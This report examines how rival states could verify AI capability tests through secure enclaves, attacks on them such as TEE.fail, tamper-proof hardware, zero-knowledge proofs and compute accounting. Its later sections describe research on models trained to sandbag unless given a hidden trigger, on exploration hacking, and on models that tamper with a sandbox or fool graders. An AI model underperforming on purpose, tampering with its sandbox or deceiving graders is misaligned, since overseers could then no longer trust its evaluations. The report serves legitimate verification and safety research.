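Two evaluators tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

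All the partners wanted to keep the questions out of Google's training data. Isaac and colleagues compare a model trained on the questions to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models examined were trained on leaked benchmark data. Companies have long promised not to record evaluators' questions, but outsiders have to trust them, and a company could break its promise by accident.

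The enclave ran on Google's own cloud. It used an Intel processor with encrypted memory and a single Nvidia H100. Google streamed the weights into it, and AVERI sent in encrypted questions. Access in AVERI's test was divided as follows:

| Item | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Supplied them | Could not see them |
| Questions | Could not see them | Encrypted them before upload |
| Model's responses | Could not see them | Decrypted and graded them |
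| Code that ran the model | Supplied it | Could not inspect all of it |
| Attestation report | Its services signed and verified it | Relied on Google's services |

The last two rows contain the main gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. They had hoped to run the model using only open-source operations, so that the approved list would cover everything Google hid. This proved too big an engineering job for the project, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed outside the check, which AVERI knew and accepted.

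The enclave's operating system also fell short of the ideal. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy. In principle, a cloud company can break into an enclave only with the manufacturer's help. Here Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and because its services also signed and verified the attestation report, the evaluators had to trust it more than the basic design requires.

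These gaps matter less in a partnership than in an inspection. Google wanted a score that outsiders would believe, and it would have gained little by stealing a few prompts from a partner it had invited. The main risk was that the questions would accidentally leak into later training, and the enclave protects well against that.

The test also measured resistance to harmful prompts rather than capability. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as a measure of how well a system resists prompts designed to bring out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does well whether or not it knows how, so a model far above a weapons threshold could get a perfect score. An inspector checking a capability threshold wants to know what the model could do if it did not refuse, and might first have to train the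 refusals out of it.

The pilot also did not produce a yes-or-no result. In the general design that Trask and colleagues propose, the enclave sends the evaluator only overall scores, but in the pilot AVERI's staff read and graded the individual responses. That is reasonable between partners and improves the grading, but a rival's inspector who read every response would learn far more about the model than whether it had passed a capability threshold. An enclave could hide the responses if a program inside it did the grading, and both sides would then have to accept the program's grades.

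### What attackers have done to enclaves

Researchers have found weaknesses in enclaves since companies began selling them. Two findings from 2025 matter most for an inspection, because one concerns the layer that users cannot rebuild and the other the key that signs the attestation.

According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check the signature on their microcode, the lowest layer of software in the chip. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode underneath the enclave. The argument that every buyer receives the same low-level code assumes that only the manufacturer can change it, which was not assured until AMD fixed the flaw.

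In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), another name for enclaves. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The researchers used these recordings to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the keys included, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines in good standing.

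The theft of an attestation key is especially serious because whoever has one can sign a report stating that an approved program is running in a genuine enclave when it is not. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips, and could run AI programs with no protection while the attestation still passed. In an inspection, a host with such a key could receive the inspector's secret questions on an ordinary computer, read them, and return whatever answers it liked. The inspector would see a valid certificate and the expected hashes. Refusing old software versions would not help, because the attack worked on up-to-date machines.

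The attack requires physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek, and control of the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A cloud customer can reasonably treat this as unlikely, since it would take a dishonest employee with the right skills and a few minutes alone with the right server. But a state that holds the machine meets both conditions from the start. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix.

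The Gemini test relied on the same Intel and Nvidia protections that TEE.fail defeated. The result was still useful because AVERI had reason to believe that Google would not attach a probe to its own servers. An inspector without that assurance can trust an enclave in the host's building only as much as they trust the guards around it.

If the inspector keeps the machine, the host has the opposite worry. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A state could hardly justify sending a model file that expensive to a rival's data centre if a device costing less than a laptop might recover the key that protects it.

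### Whether a large model fits

The H100 in the Gemini test has 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in a single byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 25 chips just to store its parameters, with no room for the working data it produces as it runs. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so the protection must cover both the chips and the connections between them.

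Manufacturers and cloud companies have been working on protecting jobs that run across several chips. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that protected AI chips did not yet support such jobs, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. A month later, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google announced protected clusters of machines with H100 chips for training and running models. Trask and colleagues' 2026 report still listed evaluation across many machines as their next milestone. So the components are on sale, but the published double-blind test of a proprietary model used one chip and a model small enough to fit on it.

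A larger cluster may also leak information in new ways. The organisers of the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about a model, even if the messages were all encrypted. They listed this as a problem for future research. Encryption does not slow the computation much. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5 percent.

### When one side makes the chips

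In an enclave test, the chip maker could rig the chip, just as the side that builds the detector could rig it in a warhead inspection. Trask and colleagues describe the protection as strong if the user believes that the cloud company and the manufacturer have too little reason to collude. This is a sensible assumption between companies, because a manufacturer caught helping one customer spy on another would lose its other customers.

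It is much weaker between states. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose products both pilots relied on, are all American. A Chinese inspector testing an American model on these chips would have to trust that the US government had not obtained the keys inside them or persuaded a manufacturer to cooperate. A manufacturer could cooperate without altering a chip. It could issue a certificate for a key kept on an ordinary computer, which could then sign false reports, much as a host with a stolen key could.

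If an American inspector tests a Chinese model on American-designed chips, the Chinese host is at risk because its weights would sit in hardware designed by a rival's firms. On Chinese chips, an American host would worry about its weights, and an American inspector would worry about a forged result. The two sides could run each test twice, on one machine from each country, and compare the answers. This would make a forged result harder to hide, but it would also put each side's secrets inside a machine built by the other, and a leaked secret is harder to recover from than a forged result.

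The argument that low-level code is the same for everyone does not help much here either. Identical code would prevent a cloud company from aiming a hidden weakness at one customer, but a government might accept a weakness in every chip if only its own specialists knew how to use it.

Inspectors also could not rule out such a weakness by examining the chip. The analog warhead circuit has about 500 parts, while an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so taking apart randomly chosen copies would be far less likely to expose an alteration.

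Scher and Thiergart reach a similar judgement. They think enclaves could let two countries run only code that both had approved, without either seeing the other's data, and that basic versions would be available soon. But they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

They also point out that physical access can often substitute for better technology. In an AI test this might mean a small computer in a room that both sides guard, with cameras and seals to show whether anyone has attached a probe. The methods that Britain, Norway and the United States practised in weapons plants would be directly useful, but they would have to start early. If the host held the machine for a month before the inspector arrived, the host might already have extracted the attestation key, and even perfect seals applied after that would not undo the compromise. Reference warheads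 pose the same problem, so inspectors have to follow them from the missile base.

Scher and Thiergart call for early work on mutually trusted data centres, in which all parties are confident that nothing sensitive will leak. They describe these as "a tall order".

### Hardware designed for rivals

The most developed proposal for hardware that rivals could both accept is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues, including David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, set it out in a report commissioned by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A FlexHEG device should withstand attacks by a state that physically possesses it, whereas commercial enclaves protect customers from cloud companies.

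The device has two main parts. The first is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose chip that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. It can encrypt data, sign statements about what the AI chip has done and combine its records with those of other devices. The second is a tamper-proof enclosure around both chips and their memory. If anyone tries to open it, the device wipes its secrets, including the key that signs its statements. The designers could also make the device destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Because the enclosure contains the memory, an attacker could not simply place a probe between the memory and the processor, as in the TEE.fail attack.

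Trust in the device would have to come from several sources:

- The design would be open, so that experts from every country could examine it.
- Inspectors would take random samples of the components and reverse-engineer them to check that they matched the published design.
- All parties would monitor the factories that make the enclosures and guarantee processors.
- The chip factories themselves would come under monitoring too, with an international register of powerful AI chips.

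These steps resemble the joint design, random selection and chain of custody that warhead researchers worked out for radiation detectors. They would have to cover a much larger industry, and the complexity of the AI chip would still be a problem. The guarantee processor can at least be simple, and Petrie and colleagues want it to be a standard open-source design. In effect, they surround a chip that can't be checked with a device that can. This may not be enough if a hidden function in the AI chip could mislead the guarantee processor, for example by reporting memory contents other than those it was using.

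Petrie and colleagues imagine the technology developing in stages, with companies first adopting better chip security to protect their own weights and satisfy export controls. Early devices might combine existing enclave features with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor, and rely on locks, seals, sensors and cameras for physical security. If governments then needed an agreement quickly, they might adopt this equipment as a stopgap, although Petrie and colleagues accept that it would not be entirely trustworthy because it would have been made without international monitoring.

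Estimates of how long this would take depend on the standard required. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues wrote that very high physical security and sophisticated checking software could take several years.

Testing a model would take far fewer devices than verifying that nobody is training a forbidden one, which would require FlexHEG devices on nearly all the world's powerful chips. To test a model with a trillion parameters, the two sides might start with a few dozen trusted chips, though they would need more for fine-tuning or for thousands of attempts at hard tasks. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even a small prototype quantity of internationally verifiable hardware could support tests between states. A jointly built testing machine is therefore a more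 realistic first project than a worldwide system, although it would not by itself show that the host had brought the right model.

FlexHEG devices could also require regular capability tests during training and automatically refuse to continue once the model's score passed an agreed limit, so the host could not keep training in secret between inspections. This makes the quality of the tests more important, because the host would benefit greatly from keeping its scores low. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to design tests that still work when a developer has trained its model to underperform. The devices might be able to verify that no such training had taken place, but the researchers expect this to be very hard without exposing how the host trains its models.

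## Proving which model was tested and that its score is true

Some cryptographers want to replace the trusted chip with mathematical proofs. The host would run the model on its own computers and prove to the inspector that a particular file of weights produced the answers. The inspector would check the proof on a different computer, using software that its own government could write, so neither side would have to trust a machine that the other had touched.

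### Fixing the model with a commitment

Before the test, the host hashes the whole weights file into a short number, often 32 bytes long, and publishes it as a commitment to the weights. The hash identifies the file without revealing it. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the host can't later replace the weights with another file and claim that nothing has changed.

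The host has to publish the model's fingerprint before it sees the questions. Otherwise, it could train a copy of the model to fail them, publish that copy's fingerprint, and truthfully prove that the copy did badly.

Proof systems also need to open small parts of a commitment. They usually do this with a Merkle tree, which is built by cutting the file into blocks, hashing each block, and then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. If the weights fill 2³⁰ (about a billion) blocks, the host can show that any one block belongs to the committed file by revealing that block and 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

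### From a commitment to a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out how to get from a commitment to a proven test score:

1. Software converts the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that connect the question, the weights and the answer. It also produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
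2. The host runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and records the answers.
3. For each question x and answer y, the host combines the proving key pk with the weights W to make a proof π, written Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π. The proof contains the answer and the fingerprint H(W), but not the weights.
4. The inspector checks every proof, confirms that they all contain the same fingerprint, and counts the correct answers.

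Checking is much faster than repeating the calculation because some arithmetic has shortcuts. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that A × B = C, where:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], C = [4 6; 10 13]

The last entry of C should be 12. To detect the error without redoing the multiplication, the inspector picks a random column of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If r is (1, 1), the results are (10, 22) and (10, 23), so the claim is false. For large tables, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B. The inspector would miss the error if the second number in r were 0, but that is very unlikely if r is drawn from a huge range. Proof systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to committed numbers, so the inspector doesn't need the tables. Zero-knowledge systems also mask the few values the inspector does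 see.

In many systems, r comes from a hash of everything the host has already sent, so the host has no practical way to control it. The inspector therefore does not need to take part, and any other government can check the same proof later. This answers the Sandia panel's objection to digital proofs.

The inspector in step 4 sees every answer. South and colleagues explain that the host could instead make a second proof that counts the correct answers and reveals only the total. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes an earlier system, ezDPS, that proves a committed model reaches a minimum accuracy on public data. Such a proof is close to a green lamp, though ezDPS handles classical machine learning rather than large language models.

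Counting works well if a simple program can mark the answers. It is harder with tests such as HumanEval, where the grader has to run code the model wrote. In a test of hacking skill, the proof would have to cover the computer under attack as well as the model, or the inspector would have to see and grade the model's output.

### The models that provers can handle

Early systems handled only small models. South and colleagues demonstrated theirs on image classifiers and on nanoGPT, a small language model. They used the EZKL toolkit, which, according to *NanoZK* (2026), ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when a model's internal vectors were more than 512 numbers wide. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presented ZKAudit, which also proves that a model's weights came from training on a committed dataset. It worked for image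 classifiers and simple recommender systems. Both methods hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, or general design.

Language models seemed out of reach for a while. *TopLoc* (2025) cited a cost at which proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) would take about 23 days, and checking it another 18. By November 2026 two systems had cut this to minutes. Anthropic released FlashProve, which it developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a prover that runs on a single graphics processor. Solberg compares both with zkLLM, a system from 2024:

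| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |

The times were measured on different processors, and the proofs cover different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one generated token in each window of 1,024. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the researchers tried checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. Sable's proofs leak some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights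 are already public.

Proving a model's output with FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as generating it with vLLM, a common program for running language models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That would be practical for a test. If an inspector ran 300 attempts at hacking tasks, each using 100,000 tokens, one processor could prove all 30 million tokens in about 76 hours at FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second.

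The greater obstacle is the length of each attempt. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, the text a model takes into account at one time. Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens, and it ran out of memory at about 32,000. A hacking attempt in which the model reads code, runs commands and studies the results would be too long for either system.

### What the proof leaves to the host

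Computers normally run AI models with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of the additions. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. On ordinary text, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original model 6.8 percent of the time in one set and 9.4 percent in another, according to Solberg. If the differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version at every position.

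The whole-number version may also differ in ability from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, while the original scored 83.2 percent. A gap this small matters only near a threshold, but nobody has measured the gap on long hacking tasks, where one wrong step can ruin an attempt. A host could present a proof for the whole-number version and use the original, which might be slightly more capable.

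A host that wants a low score can also interfere with the replies. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid, so a host could stop the model just before it finished an attack. FlashProve does not check random sampling either. Language models often choose each token partly at random, and a host that controlled the randomness could run the model many times and submit its worst attempt. Sable's proof covers the stopping rule, and its random choices depend on a number the client supplies. An inspector from a rival state would need both protections.

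The inspector must also trust the checking program. FlashProve's team used Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow checker in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Two governments could each write their own checker from the published protocol, and any disagreement between them would reveal a mistake in at least one.

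Inspectors would need a proof system with a published protocol. The company Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made proofs practical, and it reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model from FlashProve's. According to Infobae, Attestable has not published its code, so an inspector could not rely on its system.

### Hiding the questions as well

These proofs keep the host's weights secret, but not the inspector's test questions. In the design by South and colleagues, the questions are public. In FlashProve and Sable, the host must see the prompt because it runs the model. The host can't use the questions to change its answers in that test, because the commitment has already fixed the weights, but it can record them and train its next model on them. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from commercial testing. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for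 AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set, because questions sent to a company's servers may not stay secret.

Homomorphic encryption would hide the test from the host. The inspector encrypts each question, the host runs the model on the encrypted text, and only the inspector can decrypt the answer.

Secure multi-party computation instead splits every secret number into random shares. Suppose one of the host's weights is 7, the inspector's input is 5, and the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The host splits 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, and the inspector splits 5 into 81 and 24, which add up to 105. The host ends up with 52 and 81, and the inspector with 55 and 24. Neither pair reveals the other side's number. To add 7 and 5, each side adds its own shares, which gives 33 for the host and 79 for the inspector.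 These add up to 112, and the last two digits are the answer, 12.

Multiplication is harder because the product of 7 and 5 includes 52 × 24 and 55 × 81, and each of these needs one number from each computer. The two computers have to exchange extra messages to calculate them, and a large model multiplies billions of numbers for every token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that both techniques add significant overhead to running a language model, and that much of the overhead in multi-party computation comes from this communication.

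Neither technique shows by itself that the host used the right model. A host that cannot read a question can still run a weaker model on it, so the inspector would also need a proof, which would add its own overhead to the technique's. Fine-tuning would add still more, because the host would have to train its model on data it couldn't read. Even without encryption, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of answers, because training takes much longer, each step depends on all the earlier ones, and the process often involves randomness.

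### A file instead of an object

In the zero-knowledge warhead protocol, a host with a hoax item has about a 3 percent chance of passing five rounds. Solberg calculates that, under standard assumptions about hash functions, a false Sable proof has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing, or 1 in 10³¹. A digital proof has no detector noise or misaligned items, and altering a single weight changes the fingerprint.

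But the two probabilities concern different kinds of fraud. The warhead protocol compares real objects, and if the chain of custody holds, technicians then dismantle the object that the inspector measured. The digital proof establishes only that a file with a given fingerprint produces the reported answers. A host could commit to last year's weaker model and still produce a valid proof of its low score. Making a convincing hoax warhead takes special materials and skilled work, whereas an AI developer already has weaker models.

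An AI inspector could pick a working server at random and ask for the fingerprint of the weights it is running, just as a warhead inspector might choose a reference item at random from deployed missiles. A match with the tested model's fingerprint would show that the server was running that model at that time. A warhead needs checking only until technicians have taken it apart, but the host can copy a model, fine-tune it or give it new tools the next day.

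Bucknall and colleagues explain that a company may also be tempted to use one version of a model for an audit and another for its users, because the version users like best may not be the one that does best in the audit. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A commitment would do this well, as long as the inspector can link it to the model that people use.

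### Linking the test to the model in use

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure enclave could attest to which weights and code are running, both during testing and in everyday use. An inspector could then compare the two reports and reject any mismatch. This would work for servers in the scheme, but the host could run a different model on other machines. It could also run the approved weights with better tools on a separate computer, which might push the model over a capability threshold without changing its fingerprint. If the host had extracted a chip's signing key, the reports themselves could be false.

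**Checks of sampled outputs.** South and colleagues propose a way to check a model in use without trusted hardware. A user who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that the committed model produced it. The host answers users at normal speed and makes a proof only when somebody asks for one. Random challenges can cover a large service fairly cheaply. Suppose the host secretly uses another model for one reply in 1,000. An inspector who challenges *n* random replies will catch at least one with probability:

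1 − (0.999)ⁿ, or about 95 percent for 3,000 challenges

At FlashProve's speed, one processor could generate proofs for 3,000 windows of 1,024 tokens in less than eight hours. But the host would have to serve the whole-number version of the model, because otherwise most honest replies would fail.

Other checks need less computation but give up some secrecy or certainty. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. In its own tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But checking the fingerprint requires running the same model, so a rival inspector would need the weights or a shared trusted machine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the internal calculations and reveals a few of them along random paths. It took milliseconds for a model with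 7 billion parameters, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds. Each check reveals some of the weights, and a single check may miss cheating that repeated checks would eventually catch.

All of these methods need an output to check. If the host keeps a stronger model for its own hackers or weapons laboratories, an inspector never sees its outputs and so cannot challenge them.

**Accounting for computing power.** An inspector could instead look for chips whose work nobody can explain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two goals. Inspectors have to check the uses of AI chips that a state declares, and they have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The plan has six layers, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence:

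- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as a data centre's power use
- programmes that protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The host declares what its chips did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs on a physically secure set of computers that both sides trust. The inspectors then check whether the declared jobs add up to the total computing that the sensors' power readings suggest. If the totals match, too little computing is left over for a forbidden project.

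The chip-hours that inspectors can't explain still matter. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can explain 97 percent of them, the remaining 216,000 equal 300 chips running all month. That is probably too little to train a leading model from scratch, but plenty to fine-tune one. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, the 300 chips could also hold 23 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, and a few copies might be enough for a hacking campaign.

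A host could overstate how much computing a declared job needed and use the difference for something else. It could also repeat the same operations to fill its records, or design fake code and data that pass a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's true power use and detecting faked code as open research problems. They also limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so that it does not intrude on smaller work. Much fine-tuning and most ways of adding tools to a model fall below that scale.

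Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and closely monitoring that data centre. This would limit copying if the inspectors knew where every copy was when monitoring began and had established that nobody had taken one before then.

Staff may notice violations that technical checks miss; an engineer might know, for example, that a second model exists. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but that hosts could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. How well whistleblowing and interviews work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Training a new leading model in secret would involve a large team, but a few trusted engineers could fine-tune one that has already passed its test.

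## Hiding the inspector's elicitation methods

A proof can establish that a score came from the right model, but a low score means little unless the inspector tried hard to raise it. Warhead inspectors can share almost everything about how they measure. Britain and Norway even benefited from publishing their algorithm, because researchers could rerun it and find faults. An elicitation method, however, loses value once the host learns it, so the inspector has to keep it secret while using it on the host's model.

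It can also be worth hiding how an inspector scores a system. Bucknall and colleagues describe an owner who knows that an evaluator will judge a classifier only by the share of true cases it catches. The owner can raise that share while making the classifier worse in other ways, for example by having it flag nearly every case.

### What can run behind the barrier

Most of what an inspector wants to hide is text or software, so the inspector can encrypt it and send it into a secure enclave.

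| What the inspector hides | Can an enclave hide it from the host? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Yes, as in the 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The inspector needs new ones if they ever leak |
| Prompts | Yes, if the inspector writes them beforehand | Nobody can rewrite a prompt that works badly |
| Tools and simulated networks | Yes, if everything fits inside and needs no outside connection | The tools have to do much more than arithmetic |
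| Fine-tuning data | Yes, if the enclave can train a model as well as run it | The trained copy retains some of what the data taught it |
| Grading rules | Yes, if a program can apply them | The host can't tell whether the rules are fair |

The fine-tuned copy must never leave the enclave. A host that got hold of it would have a more capable model and could study it for clues to the inspector's method.

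The two sides could avoid a dispute over grading by keeping the grading rules visible to both. In a hacking test, the rule might be that the model has to retrieve a random number from a protected machine. The host could know this rule without learning the inspector's prompts or tools, and could be sure that the inspector's hidden program won't count a harmless answer as a dangerous one. Code that both sides had approved would choose the number during the test, so the program could not simply pass it to the model.

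### Testing a model that nobody can watch

Sealing a test prevents human testers from doing much of what they normally do while it runs. If a tool fails to start or a model answers in the wrong format, a tester who reads the transcript can fix the fault and start again, but a sealed program would record a low score. The inspector can rehearse the program on a public model, though the host's model may need a different set-up. The program could also include a few easy tasks that any capable model should solve, and report "inconclusive" if the model fails them. A host that wanted to avoid a result could train its model to fail the easy tasks, so the two sides would have to limit the number of inconclusive tests.

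Testers also adapt to what a model does. If it finds a security flaw but doesn't exploit it, a tester may give it a better tool and discover that it was one step from success. A sealed program can react only in ways its author planned.

Long tasks make testing behind a barrier more demanding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the 2024 enclave pilot under its earlier name, has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it on a budget of under 30 million tokens. To run such a test behind a barrier, the inspector would have to put the whole simulated network inside with the model and keep it running throughout.

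The tools are also the hardest part for the host to accept. A hacking test has to let the model run commands, write files and send messages between simulated computers, and a list of approved operations strict enough to reassure the host would forbid much of this. The host would instead have to rely on the enclave's outer boundary and on a rule that only the result can leave.

The model itself might attack the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with cybersecurity evaluations, because the machine would halt if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox (the isolated space where it works) or the software around it. But if the host and inspector are rivals, the host could train its model to tamper with the software and so end any test the host wanted to avoid. The two sides would have to agree to count such a halt against the host.

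Open-ended answers need a grader inside the barrier. A program can check whether a model retrieved a number, but it can't easily judge whether a plan for a chemical weapon would work. Another AI model could grade such plans, but the inspector could not check its grades. A host that knew which grader to expect could also train its model to write answers that the grader would misjudge.

### How far effort moves a score

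An inspector who seals a program must decide in advance how much effort it will make. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this decision matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts the software reported whether each answer was right.

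| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
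| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points is little more than one extra task solved. The evidence from hacking is stronger. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 exercises that require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8 percent of the hacking tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

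Feedback and the number of attempts also affected the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to submit more answers added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. A sealed program could give this feedback automatically if it contained the answers. Splitting the same budget into ten short attempts instead of using it on one long attempt raised the share of tasks solved from 42 to 61 percent on that exam, but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath. The inspector would have to guess the best split for each kind of task or pay to try several.

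McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower limit on what models can do. They also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks, so a budget that is adequate for one generation may be too small for the next. They recommend reporting a model's score across a range of budgets, but a barrier with one lamp could show only whether the score passed the threshold at the budget sealed into the program.

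### Models that hold back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect a model trained to underperform. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse than they could unless their input contained a hidden trigger. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors to make them look suspicious.

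A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine the models' internal workings, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

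Training worked much better than that score suggests. The blue team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution from each of several tests, which restored its full performance on those tests. The team ran out of time before it could do the same for hacking tasks. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking task, and its score rose by about 35 points. That was far more than Oak had been hiding, since the trigger raised its score by only 13.

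The same training also helped some honest models. One gained 10 points on a difficult science exam. Most of the models became nearly perfect at a game of tic-tac-toe, probably because their opponent always played the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence. An inspector would therefore need to train on tasks that differ from those in the test, but not by too much. Training on solutions to other kinds of problem brought out much of Cedar's hidden ability but none of Oak's.

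The game matches an inspection fairly well, because a rival host could train its model to hold back just as the red team did. The evidence is limited, though. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked in this way may be easier to unlock than ones that hold back without being trained to. With only one blue team, the study also could not estimate how often such a search would succeed.

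When nobody can supply a correct solution, testers can use reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever scores well. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to avoid trying good answers on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning because it had little to strengthen, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered their abilities.

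An inspector could also change the model's internal workings directly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that altering selected parts of a model can reveal hidden ability, while barely changing the accuracy of an honest model. That could reduce false alarms, although the experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made to underperform.

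Fine-tuning on correct solutions has the most consistent support in these experiments. It also makes secrecy more important, because to check for a weapons-design skill, the inspector might have to supply a correct example of it, which neither government would want the other to see.

### One model with three time horizons

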